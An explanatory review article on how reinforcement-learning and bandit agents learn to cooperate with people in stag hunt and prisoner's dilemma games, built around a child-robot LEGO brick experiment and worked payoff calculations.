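# How well learned cooperation between people and artificial agents holds up across different human strategies

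## Background: games, human strategies and learning agents

Learning agents are programs and robots that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. When such an agent works or plays with people, its reward depends on their choices as well as its own. It can therefore learn to cooperate or to stop cooperating, depending on whether they cooperate in return. Research on the subject combines game theory, laboratory experiments on how people play, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

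*Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with toy bricks for schoolchildren and a robot. The robot and a child each hold three bricks and decide independently whether to play them or keep them. If both play, each ends up with five. A player who keeps their bricks always has three, but one who plays while the other keeps ends up with none. Suppose the same robot plays in two schools, where it meets a new child every round and each child has watched its previous game. The numbers here are invented. In the first school, eight children in ten play their bricks if they have just seen the robot play, so a robot that always plays earns an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 bricks a round, against 3 for keeping. In the second school, only four in ten do, so always playing earns an average of 2. A robot that learns from its rewards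 will settle on playing in the first school and keeping in the second, although its program is identical in both.

The schools differ in the human strategy profile, the mix of rules by which the people an agent meets decide whether to cooperate with it. The size and direction of the profile's effect depend on the game.

### Three settings

Game theorists describe a game with two choices, cooperate or defect, by four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines the game as a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and players have at least one motive to defect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the two possible motives greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator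 (T − R), and fear, the loss avoided by not trusting a defector (P − S).

The brick game is a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is best for both players but cooperating alone is worst. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs below come from *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which compared human players with learning algorithms. R is 40 in one of its three versions of the game.

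| Payoff to the agent | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, agent cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, agent defects | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, agent cooperates | 40 | 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, agent defects | 50 | 25 |

In the stag hunt, greed is negative (3 − 5 = −2) and fear is 3, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed is 10 and fear is 13, so even certainty that the other player will cooperate is no reason to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues keep R above 31, the average of 50 and 12, because below that two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

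In a common-reward task all team members receive the same score, so nobody can gain at a teammate's expense. The usual example is Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. In the version that *NestRL* (2026) describes, every delivered dish earns each cook 10 points, and each recipe needs an ingredient from each side of a counter that neither cook can cross. Teammates can still fail to coordinate. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task, in which two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Two agents that pick at random will meet one time in four, but an agent that has learned always to go to the north landmark will never meet a partner who always goes south. A shared score also makes learning harder because it does not show which teammate earned it, a problem that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*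 (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls credit assignment.

These differences limit how far results from one game apply to others. An agent that performs well with strangers in Overcooked can fit in with other people's habits, but its performance doesn't show whether it would exploit them, because the game gives it no opportunity to do so. The two dilemmas also differ in the best reply to people who always cooperate. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to cooperate, which earns 5 rather than 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is to defect, which earns 50 rather than 40, so a reward-driven agent will tend to learn to exploit them.

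### The strategies people use

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every history of play. A few simple strategies recur in the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore what the other player does. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches if it did not, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.

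The rules lead to different outcomes when two players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, because each retaliates for the other's last defection. Two grim trigger players never cooperate again. If both play win-stay-lose-shift, the accidental defector did well and so defects again, while the victim did badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both return to cooperation in the following round.

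Many models describe a person's rule with two numbers. The person cooperates with probability p after seeing the agent cooperate, and with probability q after seeing it defect. Every pair is a point in a square, and Neto and colleagues name the four corners. The table lists these names and what an agent earns per round at each corner if it always cooperates or always defects, using the payoffs above.

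| Corner | p, q | Matching strategy | Stag hunt: cooperate / defect | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Trust | 1, 1 | always cooperate | 5 / 3 | 40 / 50 |
| Never Trust | 0, 0 | always defect | 0 / 3 | 12 / 25 |
| Trust Cooperators | 1, 0 | tit-for-tat | 5 / 3 | 40 / 25 |
| Trust Defectors | 0, 1 | the reverse of tit-for-tat | 0 / 3 | 12 / 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation is better than steady defection at only one corner, Trust Cooperators. Conditional cooperation sustains it there, meaning that people cooperate only, or more often, with those who have cooperated. In the stag hunt, q doesn't affect the comparison because defecting brings 3 bricks whatever people do.

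Two numbers cannot describe every strategy. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) separates reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move, from memory-one strategies, which also depend on one's own last move. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are not, so they have no fixed place in the square. A grim trigger player behaves like a Trust Cooperator until the agent first defects, and like a Never Trust player from then on. This makes a large difference to an agent that experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating earns 50 and then 12, a total of 62 instead of the 80 it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation, and mutual cooperation then resumes. Against grim trigger, the agent earns 50 once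 and can then earn at most 25 a round.

Averaging over a group also hides differences between its members. A group that is half Always Trust and half Never Trust has p = q = 0.5, and so does a group in which everybody tosses a coin. An agent that meets each person once cannot distinguish the two groups and does not need to, but one that meets the same people repeatedly could cooperate with the Always Trust half of the first group and protect itself from the Never Trust half.

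Experiments in which people play each other give fairly consistent evidence about the strategies they use. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, elicited players' strategies directly and found that always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up the majority. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let participants choose from about ten billion strategies by setting a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. About 30 per cent built exactly one of the same three strategies, and another 25 per cent came close. Most of the strategies contained some randomness, which decreased as players gained experience.

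That study followed a dispute over which strategies people use. From the same experimental data, one team had estimated that 55 per cent of players used tit-for-tat, while the economist Yves Breitmoser had estimated that 90 per cent used "semi-grim", a rule that cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and otherwise cooperates with one fixed probability. None of Romero and Rosokha's participants built semi-grim. Yet when they applied Breitmoser's estimation method to their own participants' choices, semi-grim came out as one of the most popular strategies. This is a good reason to think that people follow the three simple rules, with some noise, rather than semi-grim.

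The proportions change with the incentives. Among the human players Kasberger and colleagues analysed, cooperation ranged from about 8 per cent of rounds, when the reward for cooperating was small and games were short, to about 90 per cent. In the treatments with long games and a good reward for cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together made up 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated strategies. On the square, people in these experiments therefore sit mostly along the edge between Never Trust and Trust Cooperators, where q is close to zero and p is roughly the share who cooperate conditionally. Their position may change when the partner is a machine. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found in *Playing Against the Machine* that people's strategies shifted with the partner's identity.

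### How the agents learn

The bandit algorithm takes its name from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats bandits as a framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. In the brick game, playing and keeping correspond to the machines. The simplest version of the algorithm stores an average reward for each action, usually picks the action with the higher average, and updates that average with the reward it receives.

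It also needs exploration, which means trying actions that currently look worse in order to learn their value. Without exploration, one unlucky start could rule out an action for good. Neto and colleagues compare three standard methods. Epsilon-greedy picks at random in a small fixed share of rounds. UCB1 adds a bonus to each action's average, with a larger bonus for actions it has tried less often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each action's value, draws one number from each and takes the action with the higher draw, so an action of uncertain value is still chosen sometimes.

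A bandit algorithm does not track the situation it is in, so with conditional cooperators it attributes some rewards to the wrong action. Suppose the robot has been playing its bricks with Trust Cooperators and keeps them once, receiving 3. The next child has seen this and keeps too, so the robot receives 0 when it goes back to playing. The algorithm records that 0 as the result of playing, although the earlier decision to keep caused it.

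A Q-learner can avoid the error because it estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In Kasberger and colleagues' basic version, the situations are the four possible outcomes of the last round, so the estimates form a table of four rows and two columns. After every round the algorithm updates one cell, moving the old estimate part of the way towards a new one that combines the reward just received with the value of the best action in the new situation. In the example, the algorithm records the zero in the row for "I kept, the child played", and the poor prospects of that row then lower the estimate for having kept in the first place. The discount factor, a weight between 0 and 1 on reward one step later, controls how strongly later rewards affect earlier estimates. At 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third of its size, but at 0.5 it counts for less than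 a thousandth, which makes the Q-learner nearly as short-sighted as the bandit.

When an agent learns matters as much as how it learns. Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. They then froze the strategies and measured cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds. Neto and colleagues ran their bandits for 2,000 simulated rounds and measured cooperation from the first round. Their cooperation index is the share of all rounds in which the learning agent cooperates, so it includes the agent's early mistakes and is not comparable with Kasberger and colleagues' figures. A person could not play as many rounds as the Q-learners did, and Kasberger and colleagues point out that people in the laboratory need only a few rounds or a few games to start cooperating. An agent that learns during deployment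 therefore has to learn fast, and real people bear the consequences of its experiments. An agent that trains beforehand can learn slowly, but it has to practice with substitutes for the people it will later meet.

Agents of the second kind are tested on zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner they never met in training. Some of these agents still adjust after training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built coordination problems that agents can solve only by working out a shared protocol on the spot. They argue that these problems call for algorithms that adapt during play.

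### What "robust" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and an agent can have one without the others. The most common is a high average score across partners, but an agent can have a high average and still do very badly with one of them. For example, an agent that scores 10 with three partners and 0 with a fourth has a better average than one that scores 7 with all four.

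A stricter measure is an agent's score with its worst partner. Teiletche and colleagues report both measures. They tested agents trained by two standard methods: self-play, in which an agent's training partners are copies of itself, and a variant that adds partners at different stages of skill. With their worst partner, these agents scored exactly zero in the landmark task and in Overcooked. In a foraging task, however, they scored 0.71 and 0.73, close to the best result of 0.76. *ROTATE* (2025) also reports each method's lowest score with any test teammate, and Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train agents directly on the least favourable mix of partners.

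Outside common-reward tasks, the worst-partner standard can favor agents that never cooperate. In the brick game, a cooperator earns nothing with a partner who never plays, while a robot that always keeps is guaranteed 3 bricks a round, so the robot that always keeps counts as the most robust. Regret, which is how much less a learner earned than it would have with the best alternative in a given set, is a fairer measure. A robot that always keeps has a regret of 2 bricks a round with people who always play, and one that always plays has a regret of 3 with people who never do. Only an agent that finds out which group it has met can keep its regret low with both. Du and colleagues similarly want agents to reciprocate with like-minded partners and still withstand exploitation by others.

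The third property is recovery when a partner changes, which an average over fixed partners cannot measure. *CooT* (2025) tests this directly by having an agent play several episodes of Overcooked with one simulated partner and then suddenly switching to another with different preferences. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach the score it would normally get with the new partner.

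### The competing views

Researchers disagree about what would make an agent's cooperation robust. Some hold that simple learning rules suffice, because an algorithm can learn enough from how people respond to cooperation and defection without assuming anything about them. Others reply that a learner needs memory and foresight; in the simulations surveyed by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cooperation is strongest among agents that value past experience and take a long view. Still others think agents should start with ready-made strategies and the ability to talk instead of learning from scratch, since even scripted speech roughly doubled mutual cooperation in an earlier experiment with people and machines, recounted by Anwar and Georgalos. Researchers who work on common-reward tasks mostly favour training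 with many different partners, to which *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) adds a model of the current partner's strategy. *NestRL* argues that all such training falls short while the simulated partners stay fixed, because real people are learning about the agent at the same time.

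## The case for simple learning rules: a robot among children

The case for simple learning rules requires that people treat an agent better after it has cooperated, and that an algorithm can detect this by comparing only average rewards. Neto and colleagues examined the first claim by measuring how children respond to a robot's past behaviour, and the second by simulating how an algorithm would learn from those responses.

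The children's part depends on indirect reciprocity, in which people respond to how a partner has treated somebody else rather than, as in direct reciprocity, how the partner has treated them. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) give the sequence as A helping B and a third party, C, then helping A. A robot that meets many people only briefly has little chance to build a shared history with any of them, so its reputation matters more.

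Children already reciprocate in this way among themselves. Kato-Shimizu, Onishi and colleagues (2013), in *Preschool Children's Behavioral Tendency toward Social Indirect Reciprocity*, watched 5- and 6-year-olds at a nursery school and found that bystanders tended to be kinder to a classmate they had just seen help a third child. Reciprocity does not always raise overall cooperation, however. Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024), in *The roots of cooperation*, had 929 Austrian children aged 3 to 6 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even the 3-year-olds cooperated conditionally, but the share of children who cooperated was between 24 and 29 per cent whether or not they could reciprocate. Few had cooperated in the first round, so they mostly reciprocated defection. A learning robot faces the same difficulty, since its early moves affect how people treat it later.

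### The experiment

Neto and colleagues worked with 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a public primary school in a Western European country. The children played the stag hunt with LEGO bricks and added the bricks they collected to a shared tower. Each child first watched a demonstration game between a robot called Dash and the previous participant, whom the researchers had asked to play their bricks. In one condition the robot said "I will play" and moved forward to pull its bricks to the centre. In the other it said "I will not play" and stayed put, so its partner lost all three bricks.

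The partner then left the room, and the child who had been watching played one game with the robot. This time the robot always played its bricks. The child then became the partner in the next demonstration.

The robot did no learning. A researcher outside the room operated it, using a pre-recorded voice and movements that depended only on the condition.

The researchers discarded the data of 15 participants because children had kept their bricks in the demonstration when they were supposed to play them. That left 58 children in each condition. Of those who had seen the robot cooperate, 81 per cent (47 children) played their bricks with it, compared with 36 per cent (21 children) of those who had seen it defect. The difference is highly significant, at about five and a half times its standard error (t = 5.457, p < .001). The rates themselves are less certain with groups of this size, and the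 margin of error is roughly 70 to 90 per cent for the first and 25 to 50 per cent for the second.

A child might play after seeing the robot play because they want to reward it, or because they expect it to play again. Playing risks three bricks to gain two, so a child who thinks the chance that the robot will play is above 3 in 5 can expect to gain bricks on average. The experiment cannot separate the two motives, and Neto and colleagues suggest using other games to study trust on its own. The motive makes no difference to a robot learning in this game, because its reward depends only on what the children do. It would matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where a child who merely expects the robot to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

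Other experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to one school. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* (Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues, 2025), 147 children aged 5 to 12 played a repeated bargaining game with a robot and with another child, and reciprocated similarly towards both. Children aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older ones. Neto and colleagues studied this age group, so other children might respond even more strongly to a robot's behaviour, although the bargaining game tested direct reciprocity.

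Adults also consider a machine's past behaviour. In one of Harrell and Traeger's experiments, 1,985 people in the United States decided whether to give away a token that would double in value for whoever received it. About 43 per cent gave it to a bot that had helped someone else, compared with 11 to 12 per cent for a bot that had not. The gap is narrower than the children's, but the adults were giving something up, whereas the children could gain bricks by cooperating.

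### From two percentages to a chain of players

In the simulation, an algorithm takes the robot's place and the two rates become p = 0.81 and q = 0.36. The algorithm plays the brick game with one person while another watches. In the next round, the watcher becomes the player and responds to what they saw, while a new person watches. The population is infinite, so the algorithm never meets anyone twice and nobody can adapt to it.

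At these rates, a robot that always plays earns an average of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 bricks a round, against 3 for always keeping. This advantage is hard to discover because the reward for playing depends on what the robot did in the previous round. A robot that switches from keeping to playing earns an average of only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 bricks in the first round, and 4.05 in each round after that. After two rounds of playing it has 5.85 bricks, less than the 6 it would have had by keeping. It pulls ahead in the third round, with 9.9 against 9. An algorithm that tries playing once and then goes back to keeping will therefore tend to learn, wrongly, that keeping is better.

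Neto and colleagues recognise this dependence but deliberately use algorithms that ignore it. They argue that children's strategies may involve more than the robot's last move, and they did not want the algorithm to depend on a particular account of those strategies. They also wanted to find out what a minimal algorithm with imperfect knowledge can do, whereas earlier work used complex models to maximise cooperation. The argument has some force, because a learner that assumes nothing about people cannot be misled by a false assumption about them. In a chain where each person plays once, such a learner would also gain little from modelling each person, though it could still gain from remembering its own last move, as learners with memory do.

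### How the three algorithms choose

Epsilon-greedy stores an average reward Q(a) for each action a and picks at random with probability ε. After each round it updates the average for the action it took:

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + (r − old Q(a)) / N(a)

Here r is the reward just received and N(a) is the number of times the algorithm has taken that action, including this one. If playing has averaged 4 bricks over nine rounds and the tenth brings none, the average falls to 3.6. Neto and colleagues set ε to 1/128. Half of the random picks match the action the algorithm would have taken anyway, so it takes the other action once in 256 rounds on average, or about eight times in 2,000.

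UCB1 keeps the same averages but makes no random choices. After trying both actions, it takes whichever has the higher value of

Q(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of rounds so far and c, which Neto and colleagues set to 4, controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that after 100 rounds it has played its bricks 90 times, for an average of 4, and kept them 10 times, for 3. The bonus is 4 × √(4.61 / 90), or about 0.9, for playing and 4 × √(4.61 / 10), or about 2.7, for keeping. The totals are 4.9 and 5.7, so the algorithm keeps its bricks next, even though playing has paid better. Each time it does this, N(a) for keeping goes up and the bonus shrinks, so these checks become rarer.

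Thompson sampling, which Slivkins calls the first bandit algorithm in the literature, dates from 1933. It represents its belief about each action as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Successes add to α and failures add to β. The mean is α / (α + β), and the curve narrows as evidence accumulates. A round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a number from each curve and takes the action with the higher draw.
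2. It rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by 5, the highest possible reward, turns 5, 3 and 0 bricks into 1, 0.6 and 0.
3. It flips a weighted coin that comes up "success" with that probability.
4. It adds 1 to the action's α after a success, or to its β after a failure.

The coin flip comes from *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011), which used it to extend an algorithm for all-or-nothing rewards to rewards of any size in the range. The flip leaves the average unchanged but adds noise. Keeping always brings exactly three bricks, but with this scaling the algorithm records a success only 60 per cent of the time. Neto and colleagues started every α and β at 0.5 so that the algorithm would have no initial bias towards cooperation.

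The mathematical guarantees for these methods don't apply to the chain. Agrawal and Goyal proved that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for UCB1, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution and don't depend on how often the algorithm has chosen the other action. In the chain, keeping the bricks once lowers the expected reward for playing in the next round, so only the simulations can show whether the algorithms learn to cooperate.

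### What they learned

Neto and colleagues ran each algorithm 500 times for 2,000 rounds. At the measured p and q, the cooperation index was about 0.95 for epsilon-greedy, 0.93 for UCB1 and 0.60 for Thompson sampling. On average, epsilon-greedy kept its bricks in about 100 rounds per run, UCB1 in about 140 and Thompson sampling in about 800.

The first two results are good evidence for simple learning rules. Neither algorithm has any representation of children, reputation or even its own last move, and both misattribute some of their rewards, yet they cooperate almost all the time. The difference between 81 and 36 per cent was a strong enough signal for both to learn to cooperate.

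Thompson sampling had the same signal and did much worse. Part of the reason probably lies in how it mixes its actions. If a robot plays at random in a share x of rounds, its average reward for playing is

5 × (0.81x + 0.36(1 − x)) = 1.8 + 2.25x

which is higher than 3 only if x is above about 0.53. A robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 2.93 bricks when it plays and 3 when it keeps, so keeping looks slightly better. Thompson sampling starts with no preference between the actions and goes on choosing at random while its two curves overlap, which puts it close to this tipping point. Epsilon-greedy tends to repeat one action for long stretches. Once it has settled on playing, nearly all its attempts follow another round of playing and earn the full 4.05 on average.

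Randomness also matters when algorithms play each other. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies bandit learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and shows that all deterministic ones learn to cooperate with each other, without any model of the opponent. For the others, the outcome depends on how random the algorithm is and may also depend on the path learning takes. In this setting both players are learning and neither is a person, but the result supports the view that simple algorithms can learn to cooperate without understanding their partner.

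An index of 0.60 could mean that every run cooperated in about 60 per cent of rounds, or that about 60 per cent of the runs settled on cooperation while the rest settled on keeping. The difference would matter to a school with one robot, because in the second case it would have either a reliable cooperator or a robot that hardly ever plays.

The comparison between the algorithms is also less even than it seems. Neto and colleagues fixed ε and c at the values that produced the most cooperation under the experiment's payoffs, but Thompson sampling received no such tuning. The other two algorithms therefore reached 0.95 and 0.93 after being tuned for cooperation in this particular situation. This weakens the claim that simple learners need no knowledge of people. The algorithms contain none, but their designers used the conditions of the experiment to choose the settings, which somebody deploying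 a robot among strangers would have to guess.

### How much rests on 116 choices

The million simulated rounds that each algorithm played are all based on a single choice by each of 116 children at one school. Sampling error alone is unlikely to overturn the basic result. If the true value of p were 0.70, at the bottom of the margin of error, a robot that always played would still earn 3.5 bricks a round. Differences between schools or countries could be much larger than the sampling error, and Neto and colleagues name culture as a reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere. The algorithms' success depends heavily on p, q and the benefit of cooperating.

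The children chose immediately after the demonstration, in their first game with the robot. Neto and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain why about a third of them trusted a robot they had just seen defect. If so, q could fall as the robot becomes familiar. The simulation holds both rates fixed for 2,000 rounds, which would take more than 330 hours at the experiment's pace of about ten minutes a session. Long before then, a real robot would start meeting the same children again, and they would remember how it had treated them.

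In the chain, somebody also sees every move the robot makes, and the next player always acts on it. At a real school, some children would miss the last game or disagree about what it showed. The robot would then gain less from a good reputation, since some of its partners would respond the same way whatever it had done.

Another difficulty is how the experiment measured q. The partner in the demonstration was always supposed to play, so the children who saw the robot defect saw it let down someone who had trusted it. In the simulation, the algorithm often keeps its bricks when the other player does too. The model applies the same 36 per cent to both cases, although an onlooker might well judge the robot less harshly in the second. Neto and colleagues note that they left the other player's action out of the children's judgement, and that such details are known to affect how much cooperation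 reputation can sustain.

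## When simple learning rules stop cooperating

The results so far come from one school's response rates and one set of payoffs. Neto and colleagues then varied p, the probability that a child plays after seeing the robot play; q, the probability that a child plays after seeing the robot keep its bricks; and b, the number of extra bricks each player gains when both play (2 in the experiment). Cooperation collapsed over large parts of the range, and those parts differed between algorithms. Arithmetic on the payoffs explains much of this. The simulation results below are Neto and colleagues' own, as is one formula for epsilon-greedy, but the other calculations are not.

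### When cooperation pays

The robot now receives b + 3 bricks when both play, and the other payoffs stay the same. A robot that always plays only meets children who have just seen it play, so it earns p(b + 3) a round on average. One that always keeps earns 3. Steady cooperation therefore pays only if

p(b + 3) > 3, or p > 3 / (b + 3)

The threshold falls as b rises, from 0.75 at b = 1 to 0.60 at b = 2 and 0.33 at b = 6. The measured p of 0.81 is well above the threshold at b = 2. The other rate, q, doesn't appear in the threshold because nobody sees a steady cooperator defect.

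*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) gives this threshold for any stag hunt as the loss from cooperating alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from cooperating together. In the brick game the loss is 3 and the gain is b. In the paper's main example the loss is 7 and the gain is 3, so the threshold is 0.70. Neto and colleagues note that the possible loss and gain in their experiment were similar in size, and that children might behave differently if the two were further apart. A larger loss with the same gain would make cooperation harder to sustain by raising the threshold, and it would also lower p if it made children more cautious.

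Neto and colleagues' own formula allows for epsilon-greedy's random choices. A robot that has settled on playing still keeps its bricks in a share ε/2 of rounds, so that share of its partners have just seen it keep. Playing is then the better action if

((1 − ε/2)p + (ε/2)q)(b + 3) > 3

With ε at 1/128, q has a weight of only 1/256, so at b = 2 the threshold for p moves only from 0.598 when every child forgives a defection to 0.602 when none does. In the simulations, epsilon-greedy did switch abruptly to high cooperation at p ≈ 0.60, almost regardless of q.

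### The defection trap

The formula assumes that the robot is already playing nearly all the time. A robot that has drifted into keeping faces different odds, because the children who meet it have just seen it keep. If it tries playing once, it earns q(b + 3) on average. The trial looks worthwhile only if

q(b + 3) > 3, or q > 3 / (b + 3)

The threshold is the same as before, but q now has to exceed it. At b = 2, the measured q of 0.36 is well below the threshold. A single trial yields an average of 1.8 bricks, so the robot learns to continue keeping. A single trial would yield more than keeping, on average, only if b exceeded 5.33.

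Comparing p and q with the threshold gives four cases. If both are above it, playing looks better whatever the robot has been doing. If both are below it, keeping always looks better. If p is above and q is below, as at the school, each habit reinforces itself, and early luck can decide which one the robot ends up with. If p is below and q is above, neither habit reinforces itself, because playing looks good to a robot that has been keeping and bad to one that has been playing.

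The following example uses invented choices to show how a robot using epsilon-greedy can fall into the trap. The robot has played five times for a total of 20 bricks, an average of 4, and its average for keeping is 3.

| Round | The child has seen the robot | Robot | Child | Bricks | Average for playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | play | keeps (random choice) | plays | 3 | 20/5 = 4.00 |
| 2 | keep | plays | keeps | 0 | 20/6 = 3.33 |
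| 3 | play | plays | keeps | 0 | 20/7 = 2.86 |
| 4 | play | keeps | plays | 3 | 2.86 |
| Next random trial | keep | plays | keeps | 0 | 20/8 = 2.50 |

The robot got zero in round 2 because it kept in round 1, but the algorithm attributes that zero to playing. The zero in round 3 is bad luck, since about one child in five keeps even after seeing the robot play. Without the misattributed zero, the average after round 3 would have been 20/6, or 3.33, and the robot would have gone on playing. Instead it keeps from round 4 until a random choice makes it play again, which takes 256 rounds on average. The child in that trial has seen the robot keep, and there is a 64 per cent chance that they keep too. If the child plays, the average rises to 25/8, just above 3, and the robot returns to playing. If the child keeps, the robot needs two successful trials to bring the average back to 3.

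Part of this problem affects learners in general. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the hot stove effect, in which a learner that avoids options it believes to be bad corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. In his example, a learner tries an option with an average value of zero twice, then ten more times if the first results were good but only once more if they were bad. About 59 per cent of such learners end up with a negative average, although each has correctly averaged the results it saw.

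Denrell's bias disappears as the learner collects more samples. The defection trap is worse in this respect. Isolated trials of playing have a true average of 1.8 bricks, while steady playing would earn 4.05, so more isolated trials only settle the robot's estimate more firmly on the wrong value.

The children lose more from the trap than the robot does. At the measured rates, children average 0.81 × 5 + 0.19 × 3 = 4.62 bricks when the robot always plays. When it always keeps, the 36 per cent who trust it lose everything, and the children's average falls to 0.64 × 3 = 1.92. The robot's average falls only from 4.05 to 3, and its reward does not include the children's losses.

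### Why a guarantee of low regret does not help

Standard bandit algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to have low regret, but *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when a partner responds to past actions. It compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by taking another action each round if its partners had still responded to its real actions. For a robot that always keeps, the alternative would earn 1.8 bricks with children who have seen it keep. Keeping earns 3, so the robot has zero regret and its behaviour looks perfect by this measure.

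Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which also accounts for how the partners would respond to the alternative. Children who had seen the robot play would give it 4.05 bricks a round, so its policy regret is 1.05 bricks a round while it stays in the trap.

They also offer a fix that keeps the algorithm simple. The learner repeats each chosen action for a block of rounds, then updates once using the block's average reward. Suppose the robot in the brick game uses blocks of ten rounds. If it switches from keeping to playing, the first round earns 1.8 on average and the other nine earn 4.05 each, for a block average of about 3.8. This is above 3, so the robot now has evidence for playing. A block of three rounds would also be long enough, with an average of 3.3.

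The method has two drawbacks for a robot that interacts with people. First, each time the robot tries keeping, it does so for a whole block, so with blocks of ten, ten children in a row may lose their bricks. Second, the guarantee requires blocks longer than the partner's memory. The children in the simulated chain respond to one previous move, but Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against partners with unlimited memory. Their proof uses a partner whose every later response depends on the learner's first move. A person who never revises a first impression would behave similarly, and a grim trigger player comes close.

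### Why cooperation stops while it still pays

When Neto and colleagues lowered b and held p and q at the measured values, all three algorithms almost stopped cooperating below b = 1. At a p of 0.81, a robot that always played would earn more than one that always kept whenever b is above 0.70, or 0.71 with epsilon-greedy's exploration term, but none of the algorithms learned to always play when b was between that threshold and 1.

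The table suggests two reasons. Its fourth column gives the number of rounds a robot must go on playing after a defection before its total overtakes what it would have earned by keeping. The last column, which concerns chance, gives the number of rounds of steady playing needed for the typical error in the robot's average reward to shrink to the size of the advantage it has to detect.

| b | Threshold for p | Bricks a round from always playing | Rounds to overtake keeping | Rounds to detect the advantage |
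|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 3.08 | 22 | about 365 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.24 | 8 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.05 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.86 | 2 | 2 |

At b = 0.8, a robot that has just kept its bricks needs 22 rounds of uninterrupted playing before playing becomes worthwhile. An algorithm that tries it once or twice at a time will never get the benefit. Steady playing has an advantage of only 0.08 bricks a round, while each result is either 3.8 bricks or nothing, so a few children who keep can easily hide the advantage. Ganguly and colleagues make the more general point that this advantage shrinks to nothing relative to the noise as the partner's rate of cooperation approaches the threshold. They studied a different kind of learner with artificial partners, but this result depends only on the payoffs. Cooperation cannot be worthwhile below the threshold, and algorithms that have to discover its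 benefit for themselves will usually need partners who cooperate at a rate somewhat above it.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that making a robot more cautious when its partners are unpredictable makes cooperation less likely, if caution means penalising actions whose rewards vary. Keeping always brings three bricks, so only playing is penalised. With the children at the school, playing earns 1.05 bricks more than keeping on average, but its reward has a standard deviation of about 1.96 bricks. A robot that subtracted a little more than half a standard deviation would choose to keep, although four in five of these children reward cooperation.

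### How each algorithm responds to people's strategies

Epsilon-greedy needs little more than a high p to sustain cooperation. It can keep cooperating with unforgiving children because it repeats one action for long stretches. With Trust Cooperators (p = 1, q = 0), who always copy the robot's last move, each random defection leads to one round with zero bricks, followed on average by hundreds of rounds at 5 bricks. Once the robot has earned two fives in a row, a single zero cannot pull its average below 3. When p is below the threshold, the robot cooperates at a low but non-zero rate.

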